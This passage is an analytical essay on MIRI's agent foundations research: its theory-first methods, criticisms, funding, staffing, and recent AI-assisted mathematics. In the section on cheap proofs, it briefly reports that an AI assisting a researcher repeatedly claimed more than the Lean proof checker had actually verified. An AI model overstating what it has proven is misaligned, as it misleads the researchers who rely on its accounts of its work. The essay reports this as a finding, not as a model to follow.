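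One reader pointed out that engineers built steam engines more than a century before physicists had a theory of heat, so a science of intelligence might also have to wait until there are intelligent machines to study. Another replied that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's earlier discoveries about heat, so theory and engineering had developed together. Others asked how a deep theory of agency could help with safety without also helping people build more capable AI. That danger had led MIRI to keep its 2017 programme secret.

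Ngo defends the aims of agent foundations more than its results. He accepts that AI has come much closer to human-level generality without any fundamentally new understanding of intelligence. This shows that developers don't need a theory of agency to build capable systems, but it leaves open whether they need one to make those systems safe.

### Theory without experiments

In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) defended the field's lack of experiments. He spends his time reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and finds it hard to imagine how an experiment would help. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist yet, and building one to study would be too dangerous. He thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and now need to make sense of it.

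Altair compared this to the theory of computation. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936 without testing any components, before anyone had built an electronic one. Researchers later worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before they had quantum computers. Altair thought that people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have discovered the theory of computation if they had seen an urgent need for it.

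One critic, who does not work on AI safety, objected that an elegant theory can be consistent and still describe nothing real. Few pieces of pure mathematics later proved useful, but those are the ones historians remember. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat theory. The critic thought agent foundations researchers could easily test their ideas, because people are intelligent agents and language models are easy to experiment on. If a theory applies to neither, it is hard to see why it would apply to the first very powerful AI, which Soares himself expects to be a messy collection of makeshift parts with no clearly separate goal.

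Another participant defended the record of pure thought, noting that Einstein reached relativity through thought experiments and that Erwin Schrödinger predicted that genetic material would be a crystal without a repeating pattern. The participant added that most experiments also lead nowhere, so a high failure rate does not count against theory in particular. The critic replied that scientists accepted those ideas only after testing them by experiment and correcting the mistakes.

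Altair then narrowed his claim. He had meant only that he had no theory ready to test, not that his work would never have to be tested against evidence. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions fit reality, and plans to look for concrete applications once a theory makes strong predictions. He has been working for a little over three years and would not be surprised to need a few more. This answers the complaint that he has no interest in evidence, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether he is making slow progress or no progress.

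Another critic compared agent foundations to string theory, a proposed single account of all particles and forces. String theory's distinctive predictions concern energies too high for anyone to test. The critic said that agent foundations similarly avoids testing by studying idealised superintelligent systems. Altair replied that he wanted a general theory of agency, with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and the critic asked to see some of those predictions.

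A different participant offered evidence of a connection between Solomonoff's ideal theory of prediction and trained networks. The theory gives more weight to sequences that short programs can produce, and the participant had correctly predicted that language models would be fairly good at predicting such sequences without special training. Another study found that models predicted text better if they had first trained on similar artificial sequences. These connections are real, though the participant called the evidence very loose. They also concern prediction, which Solomonoff had already worked out in 1964, and do not bear on self-trust or decision theory.

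The comparison with Turing has a weakness too. Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers. Readers pointed out that Turing was trying to answer the mathematician David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any mathematical statement is provable. Altair said he was not very confident of his version. The difference matters because Turing knew from Hilbert's question what an answer would have to do, and researchers on logical counterfactuals have no such guide.

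### Looking where the light is

People often make the charge that the problems were too easy by telling a joke about a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) accused most alignment researchers of doing the same. He mainly meant people doing practical work on current AI, and he exempted many theorists.

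Wentworth described how this could happen even if nobody is dishonest. In his example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people use to check it. She sees that she is getting nowhere and changes fields. Bob works on having AIs debate each other, produces some small results and gets another grant. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not the problems they work on matter.

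He thought individual researchers also avoid hard questions without noticing. When Carol first sees the central difficulty in Alice's problem, she has no idea where to start. Within seconds she turns to an easier version, and later she justifies the switch. She might say that the full problem is impossible without a simplifying assumption, or that future AI will deal with the hard part.

Reactions were divided. One reviewer argued that much of what Wentworth condemned was a sensible preference for problems that people could solve, and that he was mostly complaining about other researchers' taste. A commenter turned the accusation on agent foundations, calling it "a castle in the clouds" and arguing that alignment research waited too long before experimenting on real models. The commenter thought theory attracted newcomers because speculation is more fun than the drudgery of running experiments.

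A former member of MIRI's agent foundations team has applied Wentworth's criticism to MIRI itself. He recalls arguing in team meetings, by 2019 at the latest, that his colleagues were also mostly working on problems because they were easier to approach. They disagreed or did not understand him, and he found nobody else to try his approach with.

In the usual method, as he describes it, a researcher doesn't know how to make an aligned AI but suspects that some broad topic, such as decision-making or planning, is relevant. The researcher finds a small part of the topic that they can study mathematically, works on it for a month or a year, and then considers what the result implies about the whole topic. He accepts that most science and mathematics advances this way, but thinks it is too slow for alignment. He would rather work directly on the central philosophical questions, using the partial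 understanding that people already have.

MIRI's own documents partly support him, because its 2013 strategy and Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda both openly favoured tractable problems. MIRI had a reason, since a problem that nobody can start on doesn't produce results either.

Another researcher who had worked on decision theory was not persuaded. He thought the problems were simply very hard and saw no reason to believe the rejected approach would have done better. A third person asked what would be left if researchers gave up experiments, formal proofs and most existing philosophy. The former team member has described his alternative only as a few guesses about method, so there is little to compare with MIRI's work.

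One early contributor, whom the paper on cooperation by proof credits with its main result, makes a more modest claim for the subject. In 2026 this person wrote that agent foundations has little connection to the AI systems now being developed and is "only" an extremely enjoyable field of mathematics and philosophy. The contributor left it to others to decide whether the field deserves money. Someone can therefore value the theorems highly and still doubt that they will make AI safer.

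### How to tell the two charges apart

If the problems were too remote, MIRI's concepts should describe trained systems badly, and no better as the systems become more capable. Ngo restated his doubts along these lines in 2020, asking how much the limiting case of very high intelligence reveals about the AI systems people are worried about.

Researchers could begin to test this now. Cifuentes's theorem describes how to recover an agent's expectations from its choices between goals. Researchers could apply this method to a series of language models, from weak to strong, and check whether the recovered expectations predict what each model does in other tasks. They could also look for natural latents inside the same models. If the theories fitted the stronger models better, the charge of remoteness would be much weaker. A poor fit at every level would support the charge, at least for those two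 theories.

Such tests would provide little evidence about whether the problems were too easy, because a theory can describe real systems accurately without addressing the question that matters most for safety. Judging that requires checking whether small results together lead to solutions of larger problems. In logical uncertainty, two papers that reviewers dismissed led directly to the solution, but in decision theory the five-and-ten problem is still open despite the theorems about Cartesian frames and factored sets.

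The evidence from corrigibility is mixed. Thornley and Nayebi proved new theorems by omitting or assuming the successor condition, much as Carol simplifies her problem. Their versions will have been worth studying if they eventually help someone deal with successors. If people keep proving theorems about single agents but get no further on the successor problem than they had in 2015, the former team member's complaint will look stronger.

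The two charges also explain different things. Remoteness would explain why developers don't use the results, but not, by itself, why progress on some questions stopped. A habit of choosing easy questions would explain why papers kept appearing while the central question of decision theory stayed open, but so would the simpler possibility that the question is very hard. To tell which explanation is right, somebody would have to work on logical counterfactuals in the way the former team member recommends for long enough to compare the results. He could not find anyone at MIRI to try it with him.

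## Would more researchers have helped?

In 2021 Scott Garrabrant estimated that an average of about four people at MIRI had worked on agent foundations over the previous decade, counting only those whose work was public enough for outsiders to judge. That is about 40 researcher-years for everything from self-trust to decision theory. A shortage of researchers could explain the slow progress, but only if more people would have had useful work to do.

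### Staff and spending

MIRI as a whole grew well beyond four researchers. The spending figures below come from ProPublica's page of MIRI's tax filings, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and differ slightly from those in MIRI's own reports.

| Year | Spending | Research staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.95 million | 3 |
| 2015 | $1.65 million | 4 in August |
| 2016 | $1.76 million | 7 |
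| 2017 | $2.12 million | About 11 |
| 2018 | $3.66 million | About 14 |
| 2019 | $6.05 million | About 19 |
| 2020 | $7.72 million | 20 in February |

The staff figures for 2017 to 2019 are estimates, which subtract later arrivals from the team of 20 that MIRI expected in February 2020.

Agent foundations got little of this growth. In 2016 MIRI hoped to reach 13 to 17 researchers. It passed that goal within three years, but most of the growth went into the 2017 programme. Even in 2016, MIRI named only six people who would work on its basic theory and five who would work on the machine-learning agenda, and some of these eleven were outside associates.

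From 2013 to 2016 MIRI spent $5.1 million, and its staff and visitors produced the work on tiling, cooperation by proof, reflective oracles and logical induction. Over the next four years it spent $19.5 million but did not publish results in agent foundations any faster. For 2018, Garrabrant had forecast scores of 3 out of 5 for decision theory, 3 for world-models and 2 for robust delegation. According to MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019), he gave the published work 2, 1 and 1. More of the year's research stayed private than he had expected, so the scores probably understate what the team achieved.

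Hiring helped at least once. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) reports that Jessica Taylor became the fourth member of the core research team in August 2015. Garrabrant joined full time that December, and in February 2016 he and Taylor worked out the main result of logical induction in a day. Soares had said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any one of five big problems within five years, and he thought logical induction was serious progress on at least two. MIRI did not reach the "very ambitious" target he had also set for 2020, a version of AIXI that is part of its own world.

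MIRI later had enough money for a larger team. In 2021 it took in $25.6 million and ended the year with net assets of $29.6 million, more than four times its annual spending. But it did not try to expand the agent foundations team in 2021 or 2022, so the record does not show what 20 or 50 people could have done with these problems.

### What 40 researcher-years can prove

Garrabrant made his estimate during a discussion with John Wentworth, who had argued that MIRI's slow progress was weak evidence about his own chances. Wentworth wanted a general theory of agency and thought MIRI had mostly pursued something else. He doubted, for example, that MIRI's proof-based models would describe the bacterium *E. coli*, which a general theory should cover. The logical induction criterion probably would apply to a bacterium, but he did not expect it to add much to older theorems.

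Garrabrant suggested that he and Wentworth disagreed about how central self-reference is to agency. Wentworth might have been studying agents in general, he thought, while MIRI studied the narrower class of agents that reason about themselves. He still thought the two targets were close, and proposed that Wentworth lower his hopes at least as much as if MIRI had spent half as long on exactly Wentworth's question. But he said this was not a large adjustment, because so few people had been involved. Wentworth accepted this.

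Some arithmetic shows why the adjustment is small. Suppose someone initially thinks the theory will take between 10 and 1,000 researcher-years, with every doubling equally likely. The chance that it takes less than 100 is then 50%. That chance falls to 41% after 20 researcher-years without success, and to 28% after 40. Someone who had expected the theory to take about 30 researcher-years should be far more discouraged, but few people who have tried to define an agent would expect it to take so little work.

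Wentworth thought self-reference would be much easier to analyse once people understood simpler agents. He granted that if he had expected self-reference to be the main obstacle, he would have taken an approach much like MIRI's. He also said he would distrust any solution to the tiling problem that did not also advance the general theory. On this view, MIRI assigned its few researchers to the hardest part of the subject first, and more researchers working in the same order would have met the same obstacles.

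Both men expected more help. Garrabrant thought the subject would probably get significantly more attention in the next decade than in the last, even after adjusting for the quality of the researchers. Wentworth put his chance of solving alignment in time at better than even, partly because he was counting on others' work, above all that of MIRI's team. MIRI stopped employing that team less than three years later.

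### Research that people cannot share out

In 2022 Soares explained why he doubted that a larger field would solve alignment much sooner. Some research can be split among people working at the same time, but some has to be done serially. He illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose alignment requires 1,000 researcher-years, of which 900 split into separate five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If very capable AI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year pieces, even if it completes all 900 years of the divisible work.

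Soares thought that studying the behaviour of an existing AI was the easiest work to divide, because many people can make observations at the same time, and that theoretical work on what minds and optimisation are was the most serial. In the history of mathematics and physics, he saw researchers build on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation was trained well enough to see the fault and young enough to start again. If alignment needs three such rounds, five years will not be enough, however many researchers the field has. One reader agreed, estimated that demanding new fields take 30 to 40 years to mature, and could not think of any group that had done it faster.

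Soares also observed that leading researchers do not "stack". If they did, a team four times as large would finish in about a quarter of the time. People with enough vision to lead tend to start in their own direction, as Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and Kosoy had. Soares guessed that assistants and good support could make a leader about twice as fast. He had tried several ways of getting more than one leader to work in the same direction, and all of them failed. In 2017, by contrast, MIRI had expected the amount of money it could use well to rise roughly in proportion to its research staff.

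Pursuing separate directions can still shorten the wait, because only one of them has to succeed. Suppose each programme would take between 10 and 50 years to succeed, with every length equally likely. A single programme would take 30 years on average. With four independent programmes, the first success would come after an average of 18 years, and with 19 it would come after 12. No number of programmes would bring it below 10. Soares acknowledged that extra people shorten the expected time at least a little. How much depends on how widely the programmes vary in length, which nobody knows.

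The history of logical induction fits part of this account. The main idea depended on two earlier results, but the whole sequence took less than three years. Taylor also contributed an idea from a separate project, and a larger team might have had more such ideas.

Corrigibility research fits the claim that newcomers start again, since most newcomers changed the 2015 problem in their own way instead of extending a common theory. They still got further than MIRI's workshops had. Infra-Bayesianism is an exception to the rule that researchers' efforts don't build on each other. Soares himself said that Alex Appel seemed to have sped up Kosoy's work, and fifteen more people later built the first agent.

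The need for serial time explains much less about why work on logical counterfactuals stalled. Nobody knows what the first step would be, whereas a problem that was merely slow should show a series of steps, each making the next possible. Another ten years would help only if somebody found that first step.

### Smarter people or different people

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the harsher conclusion that unaided humans are not capable enough to solve alignment and should first make themselves smarter. Soares has proposed enhancing human intelligence as an alternative to building AI from scratch. Even if governments halted AI development, regulators would struggle to tell when it was safe to resume. Soares considers the risks of enhancing humans far lower, and success much easier to recognise. Other people at MIRI have more hope for ordinary researchers.

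MIRI's corrigibility workshops offer some support for this view, since very able mathematicians made no progress there. But the people who later made progress had changed the question and were not obviously more intelligent.

The commenter who guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment thought the field was short of starting points. The commenter suspected that MIRI had got some basic commitments wrong and was treating its own lack of progress as proof that nobody could succeed. A field in which everyone shares a mistaken assumption can look hopeless to the people in it, then progress quickly when someone drops the assumption. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, were so sure that absolute rest existed that they spent decades looking for the aether. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the main ideas of special relativity, but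 never took the last step, even after Einstein had published it.

Stories about Einstein select for cases where a fresh start worked, but the two views do make different predictions. If the limit is human ability, people with new assumptions should get stuck where MIRI did, whereas if the limit is shared assumptions, they should get past those points. So far, newcomers have made progress on peripheral problems and stopped at the same two obstacles, correctable successors and logical counterfactuals. However, few of them were trying to explain logical counterfactuals, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about human ability.

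### Kosoy's criticism of MIRI

Vanessa Kosoy puts more of the blame on how MIRI worked. She thinks MIRI made important progress in agent foundations but missed an opportunity to do much more. In her view, it was something of an echo chamber in which the founders' ideas had too much influence, and hubris kept it from engaging enough with earlier research. She also described it as poorly organised and as "looking for nails instead of looking for hammers", presumably meaning that it looked for uses for its favourite tools rather than for the tools its problems required.

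Kosoy had not felt comfortable saying this while MIRI was paying her, although she stressed that MIRI never pressured her to keep quiet. She leads her own programme and has an interest in showing that the field can do better, but she also knew MIRI's work well and credits MIRI with supporting hers.

Other evidence supports her on some points. Schwarz, for example, thought the paper on functional decision theory was poorly connected to existing work. In 2016 someone at MIRI named technical writing as one of its main bottlenecks, and ordinary hiring can fix that shortage. But the charge of neglecting earlier research does not fit logical induction, which Garrabrant and his colleagues compared closely with older work.

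Kosoy's own programme comes closest to showing that another group could take up MIRI's questions and get further. It draws on established learning theory, and its efficient algorithm for one class of problems is better progress on world-models than Cartesian frames or factored sets. But nobody working on it has explained how a fixed program should reason about actions it won't take, and neither have academic philosophers, who certainly knew the earlier research.

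Kosoy also thinks MIRI did harm by in effect declaring defeat when it stopped, because many people concluded that any similar approach was doomed. She wants researchers in this area to have their own conferences, training programmes, university laboratories and perhaps journals, and to run experiments that test their theories. Most recruits would need at least doctoral-level knowledge, but not all would need to be original philosophers, because she has plenty of work for strong mathematicians who are good at problems that are already nearly concrete.

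### Cheap proofs

AI systems can now do much of that kind of work. In November 2026, systems at Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s, and both companies released versions of the proof that a computer can check. A month earlier, Etingof and Gerovitch wrote in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that AI could produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, with little or no human help. If MIRI's research had lacked only people to prove theorems, it could now go much faster.

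In a 2016 discussion of MIRI and its fundraiser, an employee conceded that two of the papers Open Philanthropy had reviewed contained fairly easy results. The proof in one of them had taken less than a week. The employee was impressed instead by Garrabrant's progress from noticing that AIXI fails when it reasons about itself to knowing which results to look for. An AI system that could only prove stated theorems would have saved him a few days on that paper.

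The savings are larger when people already know what they want to prove. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 478*, describes how the AI safety start-up Resolution translated the theorem on resolution of singularities, which it uses to study how neural networks generalise, into the proof-checking language Lean. A researcher worked with AI agents on a short, human-readable plan and a 112-page plan that closely followed the published literature. Another agent then directed the translation, which took about a week and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. It cost an estimated $135,000, about a fifth of what MIRI spent in all of 2013. Resolution has already used the result to extend parts of the theory, but a person chose the theorem and its proof was already known.

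Researchers have also used AI on agent foundations itself. *What comes with cheap math?* describes two months of work on when one logical inductor should trust another. The work was meant to show when people can justifiably trust an AI. The researcher asked the AI to check everything in Lean and then discussed with it what the proofs established. Several times, these discussions revealed a large gap between what the AI claimed and what Lean had verified.

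The researcher felt able to "just keep going and keep making progress", but could not say whether AI had sped up the work. Understanding the output took weeks. The model also left out difficulties that MIRI had studied for years. Its agents take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and it ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. Lean could not detect these omissions, because it checks whether a conclusion follows from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions describe the world. Agent foundations depends heavily on judging whether they do. Altair explained in *Agent foundations* that he uses mathematics to understand something real, so a definition that doesn't fit real agents is of no use to him, however many theorems follow from it.

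David Lorell and his research partner had less success. In a reply to *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, the partner wrote that Lorell tried to give a language model a task about once a day. The models were best at finding known facts. They occasionally completed a technically dense but conceptually simple proof, and they had begun to speed up the pair's programming dramatically. The models were almost always useless for anything new, producing relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. The pair were still testing newer models, which were better at the tasks earlier ones already did fairly well.

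AI contributed substantially to the mathematics of *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (October 2026), a project whose question was already clear. The project, which Richard Ngo supervised, models a person as a series of players at different times. It shows how such a person can settle into a bad arrangement with their future selves, much like the agent that presses red twice because it expects its other choice to be red.

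None of these projects shows an AI system finding the right definition for a problem that had defeated people. Some mathematicians expect that kind of choice to remain with humans. Anthropic's *Roundup Feb 2026* (2026) notes that the creators of a test called First Proof say most research consists of working out what the question is. Scott Aaronson introduced Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) as an essay on a last stronghold for human mathematicians, deciding which mathematics is interesting and worth doing.

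AI systems may acquire that judgement too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods to reduce ten faults in language models, such as deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, and starting from the humans' ideas did not improve the agents' results. So the agents chose their own approaches well. But after each attempt they got scores on public benchmarks, which do not exist for logical counterfactuals. Chen and colleagues chose the ten faults partly because they could be measured this way.

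Soares's limit would also apply to AI labour if each step still had to wait for the one before. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers this possibility for technology in general, and points out that automated researchers could improve in judgement as well as number. If an AI thought faster than a person, it could also complete dependent steps in fewer years, which adding human researchers cannot do.

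Researchers could use logical induction to test AI judgement directly. They could train a model only on text from before February 2016, because current models' training data already includes the answer, then give it Garrabrant's two partial results and ask for one criterion that covers both. The five-and-ten problem would not require a cutoff date, because nobody has written down a solution, but the researchers would first have to agree on how to recognise one.
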